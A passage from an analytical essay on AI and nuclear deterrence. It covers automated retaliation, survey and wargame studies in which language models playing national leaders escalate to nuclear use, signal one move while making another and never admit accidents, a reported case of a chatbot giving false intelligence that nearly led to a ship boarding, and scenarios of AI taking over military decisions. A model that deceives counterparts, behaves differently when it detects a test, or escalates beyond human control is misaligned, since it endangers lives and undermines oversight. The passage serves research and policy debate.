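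| **Willingness to cross the line** | Lower; 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9% | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| **Estimated chance of an accidental launch** | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

The second public survey was a harder test. It dropped a sentence telling participants that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision.

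The MPs were more willing to give in to the automated threat, even though they did not think Russia was more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or that they thought voters would more easily forgive them for backing down. The experiment did not test either explanation, and the nine-point difference amounts to only about ten people in a sample of 117.

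Making the threat explicit increased belief in it more than automating it did. Among MPs, the estimated chance of nuclear use rose by about 4 points when Putin went from a vague warning to an explicit threat under his own control, and automation added about half a point. In the first public survey, explicit threats also increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament, so a country that makes them may face a better-armed opponent later.

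Participants also learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automated system was on. A real government would rarely be so sure. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call their effects "meaningful but modest" and note that a state could bluff, getting some of the benefit of a doomsday machine without the danger of owning one. Showing rivals the source code would settle whether the system was real, but it might also show them how to defeat it. Schwartz and Horowitz think a merely plausible claim could still frighten people, especially coming from an autocrat known to distrust the army.

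A bigger limitation for MAD is that Russia in the scenario was threatening to use nuclear weapons to protect a conquest, not to retaliate for its own destruction. Most people already find a threat to retaliate more believable, so automation may add less credibility to it. The experiments are better evidence that a government might want an automated system for blackmail than that MAD needs one.

### Credibility against false alarms

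Any gain in credibility has to be worth the risk of an accidental war. Suppose an automated system has a yearly chance p of launching by mistake. Over n years, the chance of at least one false launch is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If two rivals have such systems and their errors are independent, n counts the years of both:

| Yearly chance of a false launch | One system over 50 years | Two systems over 50 years |
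|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 0.1% | about 5% | about 10% |
| 1% | 39% | 63% |

Nobody knows which row is realistic. A false launch by one side would also trigger a working system on the other, because its sensors would detect real explosions.

Keeping the system off in peacetime greatly reduces the chance of a false launch. If leaders switched it on for a total of ten weeks in 50 years, a false-launch rate of 0.1 percent per year of operation would produce only about a 0.02 percent chance of a false launch. But they would switch it on in the weeks when exercises, cyberattacks and real fighting make errors more likely. If the rate were 100 times as high in those weeks, the chance would be about 2 percent. RAND lists a false indication from Dead Hand as one of three main pathways to an unintended nuclear war.

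Tan's first-strike threshold, the size of prize that makes an attack worthwhile, can put credibility and accidents on the same scale. Let q be the chance, in the rival's eyes, that a country with surviving missiles would actually use them. Expected retaliation then falls from D to qD. Suppose q is 50 percent if a person must decide and 95 percent if a machine does. With D at 1,000 and the cost of striking at 1, as before, the thresholds are:

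| Rival's chance of disarming the country | Person decides | Machine decides, no accidents | Machine decides, 5% chance of a false launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 502 | 952 | 852 |
| 0.9 | about 57 | about 107 | about 51 |

The values in the last column fall because the rival now has an expected loss of 50 if it waits, which it can avoid by attacking first. Automation still strengthens deterrence when the country's forces are hard to destroy, but when they are easy to destroy, it makes an attack slightly more attractive than if a person had kept the decision. Horowitz and colleagues expect countries with vulnerable forces to be the most tempted by automation.

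The numbers are invented. They are based on the assumptions that people never launch by mistake, which overstates human reliability, and that the rival knows about the danger of accidents.

### What AI changes

Perimeter followed a fixed rule about physical events. To fool its sensors, someone would have to imitate the flash, shock and radiation of a nuclear explosion, which is easiest to do by detonating a nuclear weapon. A terrorist with one bomb and a way to cut Moscow's communications might fool the system, but a software trick probably would not.

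An AI system of the kind Lowther and McGiffin described would have to judge warnings before impact. This is hard because the right response to the same signal depends on how likely an attack was in the first place, and there have been no nuclear missile attacks from which to estimate that. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a real attack comes on one day in a million, and that the system never misses one but raises a false alarm on one day in 100,000. False alarms would come only about once every 270 years, yet 10 of every 11 alarms would be false. If a crisis raised the chance of attack to one day in 1,000, about 99 percent of alarms would be real.

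Lowther and McGiffin recognized this problem. An AI can master the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, but it can't practice nuclear war that way. O'Brien added that a Go player can always see where the stones are, whereas a country under attack may lose its satellites and communications one after another. Since 2019, AI has become far better at handling messy information. Simulated wars can also provide practice, but a system trained on them learns the assumptions of whoever wrote the simulation.

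Schwartz and Horowitz recount that the Soviet Union built a computer program, VRYAN, to estimate the risk of an American first strike, and fed it mostly data that fitted existing beliefs about American aggression. Its biased output contributed to a war scare in 1983, when Soviet forces raised their readiness during a NATO exercise.

Vulnerability to deception is another difference. Horowitz and colleagues warned that an adversary can craft data that makes a neural network misidentify what it sees with high confidence, or corrupt the data used to train it. They knew of no complete remedy. In a crisis, a rival would have strong reasons to try this, such as hiding an attack. Retaliation would then no longer be certain, and certainty was the automated threat's whole advantage. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which 11 to 21 percent of the groups that could exploit a cyber weakness in the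 enemy's nuclear command chose, in one scenario, to launch a nuclear attack.

A fixed rule is also easier to explain to an enemy. "If nuclear weapons explode here and our leaders fall silent, we will launch" is a clear red line. A government with a machine-learning system may not know exactly which combination of signals would make the system launch, and so may be unable to tell its rival what to avoid.

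A safer use of AI is to help people interpret intelligence they already have. In 1962 American analysts had photographs of the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk* at a nuclear storage base and later unloading in Cuba. O'Brien notes that they did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis was over. If software had matched the pictures in time, American leaders would have known that nuclear warheads were probably already in Cuba while they were planning to bomb and invade it, though they would still have had to decide what to do.

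Schwartz and Horowitz recommend stronger second-strike forces as the surest protection against automated threats, along with a treaty to reinforce existing pledges of human control. Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on such forces means accepting many American deaths before responding. The automated system they propose would not prevent most of those deaths either, because it could destroy missiles the attacker had held in reserve but not those already in flight.

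## Language models as leaders in simulated nuclear crises

Perimeter could only carry out a decision that Soviet leaders had already made. An AI in charge of a nuclear state would also have to judge what the enemy wants, choose which threats to make and decide when to back down. As far as anyone knows, no government has given a machine that job. But researchers have had large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, play national leaders in simulated crises.

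### Early simulations

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues simulated eight fictional nations, all run by copies of the same model. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. A separate model then described the consequences. The prompts stated that the models' actions would have real-world effects and did not mention a simulation.

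The team tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five escalated at times, often suddenly, and most did so even when the game began without a conflict. The nations tended to fall into arms races, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral. When they asked it to write down ideas for de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57 percent, and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Making its output less random cut the score by 48 percent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that it is too early to restrict such models in national security work. But if fewer than 50 extra words can make a model escalate less, other words could presumably make it escalate more, and in a real crisis the enemy would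 write some of the text it reads.

### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the most detailed experiment so far. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

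The players led two fictional powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals of about 1960. State Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads and a small army. State Beta had 347 warheads and far more troops. Each turn had three steps:

1. **Reflection.** The model assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's honesty.
2. **Forecast.** It predicted the opponent's next move and said how confident it was.
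3. **Decision.** It announced what it intended to do (the signal) and chose what it would actually do (the action). The two did not have to match.

Both sides moved at the same time, and neither saw the other's signal until the turn was over. They chose from a ladder of 30 options, adapted from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. The models read only descriptions of the options, without the numbers:

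| Value | Options |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to symbolic gestures |
| 0 | Return to the positions held before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven steps from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear warnings, deployments, a test explosion, a direct threat |
| 450 | A tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 575 to 725 | A nuclear attack on a homeland base, then multiple tactical strikes |
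| 850 to 950 | Threats to destroy cities |
| 1,000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centers |

The side that chose the higher option generally gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Moves at 125 or above carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an "accident" that pushed the action up by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

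Payne wrote seven scenarios, including a test of alliances, a contest between a rising and a declining power, and a race for rare minerals. Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which whoever held more territory won.

### A game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini

One of the deadline games, set to end after turn 20, began with each government learning that the other planned to overthrow it. The scenario included a warning that defeat would end the nation's independence and that "all options must be considered."

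By turn 8, one player had crossed the nuclear threshold. Gemini wrote that this changed the strategic calculation but did not end it. On turn 13, GPT-5.2, whose conventional forces had suffered badly, wrote that time pressure and the threat to its survival might bias it toward worst-case interpretations.

On turn 17, GPT-5.2 announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, and did so. On turn 18, it announced a nuclear threat but launched a conventional offensive instead. Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2 was bluffing. It predicted that GPT-5.2 would launch an all-out conventional attack on turn 19 because it would fear Gemini's nuclear superiority.

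GPT-5.2 was losing on territory when it chose multiple tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as limited to military targets. An accident then raised the action by three steps to a full attack on the capital and population centers. The game ended immediately with GPT-5.2 as the winner.

Payne presents this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint. That reading is doubtful, because on turn 19 GPT-5.2 announced exactly what it chose to do. Gemini could not see the announcement until the missiles had landed.

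### Who won, and how

The results without the self-play games were:

| | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline | Highest option chosen on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 850 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 950 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 1,000 |

Claude usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, but went further than it had announced once the crisis turned nuclear. Gemini was erratic and described its unpredictability as a tool. GPT-5.2 avoided escalation in open-ended games and lost them all, but it escalated to the nuclear level in every game with a deadline.

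According to Payne, 95 percent of games involved tactical nuclear use and 76 percent involved threats against cities. The first figure may be too high, because it counts every move valued at 450 or more, including the threats at 850 and 950. Full nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident caused it after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe move.

None of the models chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest move they made was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for about 7 percent of choices.

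### Whether threats deterred the models

Payne found 268 nuclear-level actions to which the opponent had a chance to respond. The opponent de-escalated 25 percent of the time, and 18 percent of the time when the action reached the tactical threshold. An appendix instead gives 14 percent for that threshold, or 4 cases out of 28. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 5 to 30 percent. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), an essay for King's College, applies the 25 percent figure to tactical use. Explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that") led to de-escalation 27 percent of the time.

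It's hard to say whether 25 percent is low, because Payne doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated after conventional moves. The figure also measures whether a threat makes an opponent retreat, whereas MAD only has to keep each side from launching an all-out attack. In 21 games, a model deliberately launched such an attack once.

Gemini made that one attack in a scenario where both players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. They were told, in effect, that MAD had broken down. Under Tan's threshold, a leader who believes this has a strong reason to attack, so Gemini's choice is weak evidence of how it would behave if retaliation were certain.

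The models could describe mutual vulnerability. In its game against itself, Claude wrote that nuclear parity meant "any further escalation risks catastrophic outcomes." On the same turn, it ordered multiple nuclear strikes, arguing that rivals everywhere would take advantage if it backed down.

The rules gave the models little reason to act on this knowledge. When Gemini lost the game described above, most of its nuclear forces would have survived under Payne's rules for combat losses, but the game ended before it could use them. Civilian deaths did not count against the winner either. An attack big enough to win outright was therefore safe for the attacker, whereas under MAD it would bring devastating retaliation.

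### Deadlines

A deadline has a similar effect, because nobody can retaliate after the last turn. In the race for minerals, GPT-5.2 was behind on turn 15, the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use could invite retaliation but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat." It then made a limited nuclear strike and won the mining concession.

GPT-5.2's change in behavior may therefore be partly a sensible response to a game with a known end. Real leaders face deadlines too, but the other side's submarines can still retaliate after the deadline passes. The deadline scenarios also differed from the open-ended ones in other ways, and two of them described a threat to national survival. Payne accepts that the tournament cannot fully separate the effects of the deadline and the story, but points out that each model behaved recognizably across scenarios.

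### Restraint and accidents

GPT-5.2 had the larger nuclear force in many of its open-ended games, but its opponents learned that they could escalate without a nuclear response. Payne describes it as credible for the wrong thing. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, neither side went beyond a nuclear warning in 40 turns. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini threatened cities within 16 turns.

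Restraint need not undermine MAD, because a country can refuse to use nuclear weapons first and still be sure to retaliate if attacked. Payne's scoring did not reward such a country, because the side on the higher step of the ladder usually gained ground. GPT-5.2's losses partly reflect that rule. Its opponents' reasoning is better evidence of the effect of restraint, since they wrote that they were escalating because they expected GPT-5.2 to hold back.

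The 46 accidents, which occurred in 18 of the 21 games, are more worrying. Payne's prompts invited models to consider telling the opponent that an escalation was unintended, but none did, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression. Schelling thought that accidents lead to war through the decisions they trigger, and in these games the models made those decisions worse.

### Newer models and human players

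Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Payne's tournament with newer models. Two other 2026 experiments included GPT-5.2 and several newer models, and their results differ sharply.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) posed 151 nuclear-policy scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. Telling GPT-5.2 that the state's survival was at stake and suggesting a strategic nuclear strike raised its combined rate of nuclear threats and use by only about four percentage points.

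In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single decision at the end of a scripted crisis. Their side had nuclear weapons, the opponent had none, and a launch guaranteed victory. GPT-5.2 almost always launched, even when it was already winning. When prompted in English, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 percent of the runs in which it was losing and in none of the others.

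| Test | Could the opponent retaliate? | GPT-5.2's behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, open-ended | Yes, until the game ended | Reached the tactical threshold in 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, deadline | Yes, until the game ended | Reached it in 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent | No | Launched in 93 to 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Depended on the scenario | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

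The rows count different things, but the same model appears peaceful in one test and recklessly aggressive in another. The third row doesn't prove that the threat of retaliation restrains the model elsewhere, because none of these experiments changed only whether the victim could strike back. That comparison would be the most direct test of whether MAD deters a machine.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) provides the best comparison with people. In the study, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, played through a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and three OpenAI models simulated teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also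 more likely to let an AI weapon pick targets.

The simulated teams hardly argued, and describing their members as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the teams did. This matters for anyone hoping to replace a cabinet with a panel of models, since a cabinet is useful partly because its members can object. But the game had no nuclear options, and Jensen and colleagues did not collect human answers, so there is no good evidence on whether people would have used fewer nuclear weapons than the models did under Payne's rules.

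### Objections to the games as evidence

The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that accidents in the tournament could only make a move more aggressive and that they caused two of the three full nuclear wars. Payne's paper discloses this, but it also cites GPT-5.2 as willing to reach the top of the escalation ladder, which the model never chose to do. The post adds that even the most aggressive model chose 450 or above on the ladder in at most 11 percent of its moves. Both points are fair, and they weaken the headlines more than the finding that the models readily used nuclear threats.

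The models were also trained on a great deal of writing about nuclear strategy. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, expect them to escalate because the classic texts are about threats and resolve, and because governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Much less has been written about how to accept defeat. This would explain why the models didn't use the concessions, though nobody has tested it by training a model on different texts.

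Payne anticipated the related complaint that the Cold War setting primed the models, and replied that each model played both sides and that the same setting produced very different behavior. This is a good answer to the claim that the setting determined everything, but it doesn't rule out that the setting made all three models more aggressive.

Panda and Reddie mainly object that games between models provide data about models and little evidence of how people behave in a crisis. This is a strong argument against using the games to predict human wars, but it is weaker here because the question is what would happen if models made the decisions.

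For that purpose, a bigger problem is that the models may have detected that the crises were simulated. Human wargames also lack real stakes, but the players at least understand what they are pretending to decide. Touchent found that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but answer when the question is a move in a board game. A model that detects a game might play to win, and one that detects a safety test might behave unusually well. We can't tell from Payne's experiment which of these happened, if either did.

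### Replacing human judgment

Payne doesn't propose giving models control of nuclear weapons, and writes in the essay that "No one's handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT." Payne's stated aim is to understand systems that already help people analyze strategy.

The strongest evidence is that today's general-purpose models answer inconsistently, which counts against any proposal to let them decide. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and the models gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. For 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. In one of Touchent's scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English runs and in none of the Japanese runs. Adding an instruction to do all its reasoning in English raised the rate from 40 to 93 percent.

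Human leaders are also inconsistent, and a little uncertainty about what a leader will do can strengthen deterrence. But a rival can't identify even the rough red lines of a system whose answer depends on the language of the prompt.

The critic of Payne's accident rule suggests a more modest role, in which an AI could veto a human decision to escalate but never start or escalate a war itself. This might prevent escalation over a false alarm. But an attacker who tricked the system into blocking retaliation could strike safely.

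These experiments do not show how a model trained specifically for nuclear strategy would behave. Elbaum and Panter suggest training on specialist material as a next step, and a government could train a model to follow its own doctrine, admit accidents and accept limited losses. Such a model might be far more consistent than GPT-5.2. But unlike with a president, a rival that stole a copy could run it through thousands of simulated crises to learn how much it would tolerate.

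## The false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship in 2026

The models in Payne's tournament made their own decisions, but a chatbot played a smaller part in a real crisis in the spring of 2026. An American military analyst used it to work out what a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying and passed on a wrong answer. US forces then nearly boarded the ship.

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the story for CNN on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing anonymous sources. Other outlets soon repeated CNN's account, so their reports don't independently confirm it.

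### From a query to a boarding party

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) has the most detailed retelling:

1. **The query.** During the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The information came from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii.
2. **The false finding.** The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications. It wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons program.
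3. **The report.** The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an official intelligence report, and circulated it.
4. **The preparations.** Armed personnel got ready to board the ship, and military aircraft took off.
5. **The discovery.** Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely. They learned that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

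The officials then called off the operation, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). It is unclear what made them recheck the intelligence. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst with finding the error, but CNN's own report credits officials.

Some details have less support than others. CNN had four sources for the plan to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), which reproduces part of CNN's text, attributes the account of boarding preparations to two of them. One of those two and another source said planes were in the air. The Pentagon and the Pacific headquarters did not respond to CNN. CNN could not find out what the cargo really was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product.

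A single source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war." The second claim is the weakest part of the story, because China would still have had to decide how to respond, even though boarding the ship would have been a serious provocation. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers gave the wrong location for another target. The bombing killed three people but did not lead to war.

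### Why the people involved believed it

If CNN's account is right, people took every important step. The analyst chose to trust the chatbot, and officers chose to prepare a raid. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) stresses that the model nearly misled the United States into a war "under direct human supervision." The AI only answered the questions it was given, so human control over it never failed. But the people deciding whether to use force lacked the accurate information they needed to take a meaningful part in the decision.

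A few months earlier, Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, had raised this problem in his conference slides *AI and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025). He wondered what "in the loop" would mean if the president's only information came from screens driven by GPT. Many governments have promised some form of human involvement in nuclear decisions. These promises clearly cover the order to launch but may not cover assessing a warning.

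Automation bias could explain the analyst's mistake. Chatbots write false answers as fluently as true ones, so their errors are hard to spot from the wording. The bias can't easily explain what the officers did, because they apparently didn't know a chatbot was involved. They trusted a kind of document that, according to Ynet, military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable.

The second use of AI therefore caused much of the harm. A reader of an intelligence report needs to know which statements come from an intercepted message, which from a shipping document and which are guesses. The guesses are hard to pick out once software has rewritten everything in the same official style. A label on the chatbot's conclusion might have prompted someone to check it before the planes took off.

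Time pressure probably made things worse, because the country was at war and a ship at sea may soon be out of reach. Shen Yi of Fudan University, quoted in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), warned of the risks of putting speed before verification. In January, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had released a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers." The Jerusalem Post adds that the strategy aims to give leading models to three million military and civilian personnel, and that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards. Nobody has shown that the strategy caused this error, but eliminating such barriers could also eliminate a rule that an expert must confirm a chatbot's finding.

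The number of people who saw the report may have made it seem more reliable than it was. Suppose three officers review a report and each has a 70 percent chance of catching an error. If their judgments are independent, the error gets past all three only 2.7 percent of the time. But if all three rely only on the same document, an error that fools one officer will usually fool the others, and it could get past all three almost 30 percent of the time.

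### Petrov's false alarm

In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) compares the incident with Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983. Keating suggests that people who want a human in the loop presumably imagine someone like Petrov.

Petrov was the duty officer when Soviet satellites falsely reported five American missiles, and he had to assess the alarm and inform his superiors. He later said he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles, and he didn't fully trust the new satellite system. Ground radar showed nothing, but it could not yet have detected missiles that had just left the United States. Petrov reported a malfunction without being sure he was right.

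| | Petrov, 1983 | The Chinese ship, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Error** | The system mistook sunlight on clouds for missiles | The chatbot misidentified a ship's cargo |
| **Did the people deciding know that the finding came from a machine?** | Yes | Apparently not until the final check |
| **What they could check it against** | Ground radar, after a delay | The intelligence behind the report |
| **Time available** | Minutes | Probably much longer |
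| **Cost of dismissing a true report** | Less time to respond to a nuclear attack | A missed shipment of weapons components |

Petrov had an important advantage over the officials in 2026 because he knew which machine he was doubting and why it might be wrong, while they first had to discover that a machine was involved. But they had more time, and mistakenly holding back would have done them far less harm.

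Neither case proves that people reliably catch such errors. Petrov believed his civilian education had helped him and that another officer in his place would have raised the alarm. The American officials found the mistake only at the last moment. We also hear mostly about errors that someone caught, which makes human checks look more reliable than they are.

### Slovic and Lin on present-day AI

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that current systems are dangerous enough to do so. Paul Slovic is a psychologist known for his research on "psychic numbing," in which people's concern fails to grow with the number of lives at stake. Slovic and Lin expect AI to amplify blind spots in human thinking, speed up escalation and flood leaders with more information than they can absorb in a crisis.

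The ship incident supports their general claim, since it involved neither superintelligence nor malice. It is weaker evidence for the specific dangers of escalation and information overload, because no spiral of escalation began and the officers had one neat report that seemed to settle the matter. A short, confidently worded summary may be more dangerous than too much information, because an overwhelmed leader at least knows that something is missing.

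Research such as *Computer says, "war"?* examines how AI could affect the decision whether to use force. Much of the debate about military AI instead concerns how to fight, such as which targets a system may select. AI could start a conflict on its own or advise the people who decide whether to fight. The chatbot's role in the ship incident was closer to advice, because its answer supplied the reason for using force but it did not pick a target or move any aircraft.

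An error at this stage is especially hard to correct later. Even if every officer had carried out the boarding perfectly and followed all the rules on proportionate force, it would have been a mistake. The United States would have had to justify it to China and to its own public, with a chatbot's conclusion as its main evidence.

### How AI could help

Analysts have made similar mistakes without AI. In 1993, the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After a standoff lasting weeks, Saudi inspectors with American advisers searched the ship in port and found none.

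AI might prevent some of these errors. American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, writes that advances in AI could improve how such information is processed, verified and presented. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, revisit their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. In the ship's case, a second AI system with access to the original manifest could have compared it with the report and flagged a claim that the manifest did not support, although a system built on the same model might have repeated the error.

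Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads the command where the analyst worked, said in August that faster AI-assisted intelligence was letting special forces carry out missions they could not have carried out a few years ago (Defense One, 2026). He also warned that hostile groups with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. In May, the Associated Press had reported similar unease among senior officers in *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026).

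Bradley's warning points to the opposite danger from the ship incident. A leader who has seen too many fakes may dismiss a true report, including one that exposes a false alarm. Officers therefore need a way to tell which reports deserve trust, not just instructions to trust AI less.

One near miss can't show whether AI makes intelligence better or worse overall. That would require comparing how often analysts make serious errors with and without AI, and armed forces don't publish those figures.

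### What meaningful participation requires

Both cases suggest that people who decide on the use of force need evidence from more than one source. A second source can make a large difference. Suppose that one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear components, and that a chatbot flags 95 percent of those ships but also 1 percent of the harmless ones.

| Evidence | Chance that the ship carries nuclear components |
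|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| One chatbot finding | About 1% |
| The same finding, repeated in ten reports | About 1% |
| Two independent findings of equal accuracy | About 47% |
| Three independent findings | About 99% |

The analyst may have had other reasons to suspect this ship, which would raise all of these figures. But repeating a finding adds no evidence for it. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, likewise told the Global Times that the remedy for false AI output is the old intelligence practice of checking several sources.

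Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a declaration in which a group of Nobel laureates called on nuclear-armed states to allow more time for judging whether information is reliable. The laureates also proposed that any decision to use nuclear force require two people. That rule would guard against a reckless or confused leader, but it would do little if both people had read the same false report. The second person would need separate evidence, or at least the right to question the analysts directly.

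People must also be able to refuse. An officer who expects punishment for delaying an operation will find it easier to approve a doubtful report than to challenge it. Petrov received no reward at the time, and said that his superiors reprimanded him for not keeping his logbook up to date. These incentives matter more when a machine has made the recommendation, because an officer who overrules it and turns out to be wrong has nobody else to blame.

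Finally, decision-makers need contact with the other side. American officials could have asked China about the cargo and requested an inspection, as they did with the *Yinhe*. They might have had good reasons not to, since a guilty crew could have thrown the cargo overboard once warned. Contact helps most when the other side can offer proof, as a captain can by opening a ship's hold. A president who denies having launched any missiles has no similar proof to offer. Shen told the Global Times that China and the United States could set up ways to manage such crises without sharing algorithms or military models. Such agreements would need to be working before a crisis began.

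### From a ship to nuclear weapons

Biddle says the incident could have led to human extinction. For that to happen, the boarding would have had to lead to fighting, the fighting to nuclear use, and nuclear use to an all-out exchange. At each stage, both governments would have had chances to stop.

The incident is also weak evidence about nuclear warning systems. The analyst worked for special forces, and nothing in CNN's account suggests that a chatbot can trigger a nuclear alert. American warning centers look for confirmation from both infrared satellites and ground radar, which are unlikely to produce the same error. The officers who prepared to board the ship seem to have had no comparable second source.

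Still, nuclear decisions depend on more than sensors. Petrov doubted the alarm partly because of what he believed about how a war would start, and leaders form such beliefs from ordinary intelligence reports. In the earlier example of an automated warning system, most alarms were false in ordinary times, but nearly all were real once a crisis made an attack much more likely. Suppose a false report about enemy preparations convinces leaders that an attack has become much more likely, although the danger hasn't changed. They would see the next alarm as almost certainly real when it was almost certainly false, even though every sensor was working as designed.

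The danger would depend on whether the country's forces are secure enough for its leaders to wait for more evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) recommends judging the risks of AI within a nation's broader nuclear posture and keeping meaningful human control.

The incident is more relevant to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction than to a nuclear launch. A government deciding whether to sabotage a rival's AI project would have to judge from scattered intelligence whether the rival was hiding something dangerous, and it might fear that it was running out of time to act. Its analysts would probably use AI to sort the evidence. If they mistook an ordinary data center for one running an intelligence recursion, the government might never learn of the error, because it couldn't search the building the way inspectors can search a ship.

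## Rival national AI systems at war without human decisions

People made the decisions in the ship incident, even if they had bad information. Ben Zweibelson, a retired US Army officer who directs the Strategic Innovation Group at US Space Command, has written the fullest military account of wars in which people make no decisions. Two of his articles from 2023 describe how AI could take over a country's defense, and a third, from 2026, presents a scenario in which two such AIs destroy each other.

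Little of this is directly about MAD. The main text of the 2023 articles never uses the phrase, and the 2026 article uses it once, to say the AI race is a challenge beyond even MAD. But *The Singleton Paradox* gives reasons why nuclear deterrence has worked, which show what Zweibelson thinks AI would break.

### From in the loop to under it

*Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* describes people gradually losing their role in military decisions. A drone operator who chooses when to fire is "in the loop." A base-defense operator is "on the loop" when the system shoots down incoming rockets by itself and leaves the operator to decide only when it detects something as large as an aircraft. Against swarms and hypersonic missiles, waiting for a human decision may take too long. The operator then falls "behind the loop" and can only react to what the machine has already done. If an AI eventually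 makes every important decision for a society, everyone in it is "under the loop."

People may stop understanding the system before they lose authority over it. Zweibelson sorts people by whether they are willing to work with an AI and whether they are "witting," meaning that they understand what it is doing. Victories make people more willing to work with the AI, but they understand it less as it improves. A general could keep some control through a working off-switch but not know when to use it, and would no longer be able to take a meaningful part in strategy.

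In 2023, Zweibelson tentatively expected this loss of understanding between 2040 and 2080, and rule by superintelligent machines or enhanced humans between 2075 and 2100. The war in the 2026 article takes place in 2030.

Zweibelson expects people to keep the most catastrophic decisions longest, "until perhaps an adversary signals they have given it to a superior AI." But a rival's decision to hand control to an AI would not necessarily force other governments to do the same. A missile's flight time is the same whether a person or a machine launches it, and a government whose submarines will survive an attack can still take days to respond. The pressure to hand over control would be stronger in cyber defense, where an attack can be over before anyone has read the warning.

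### The singleton paradox

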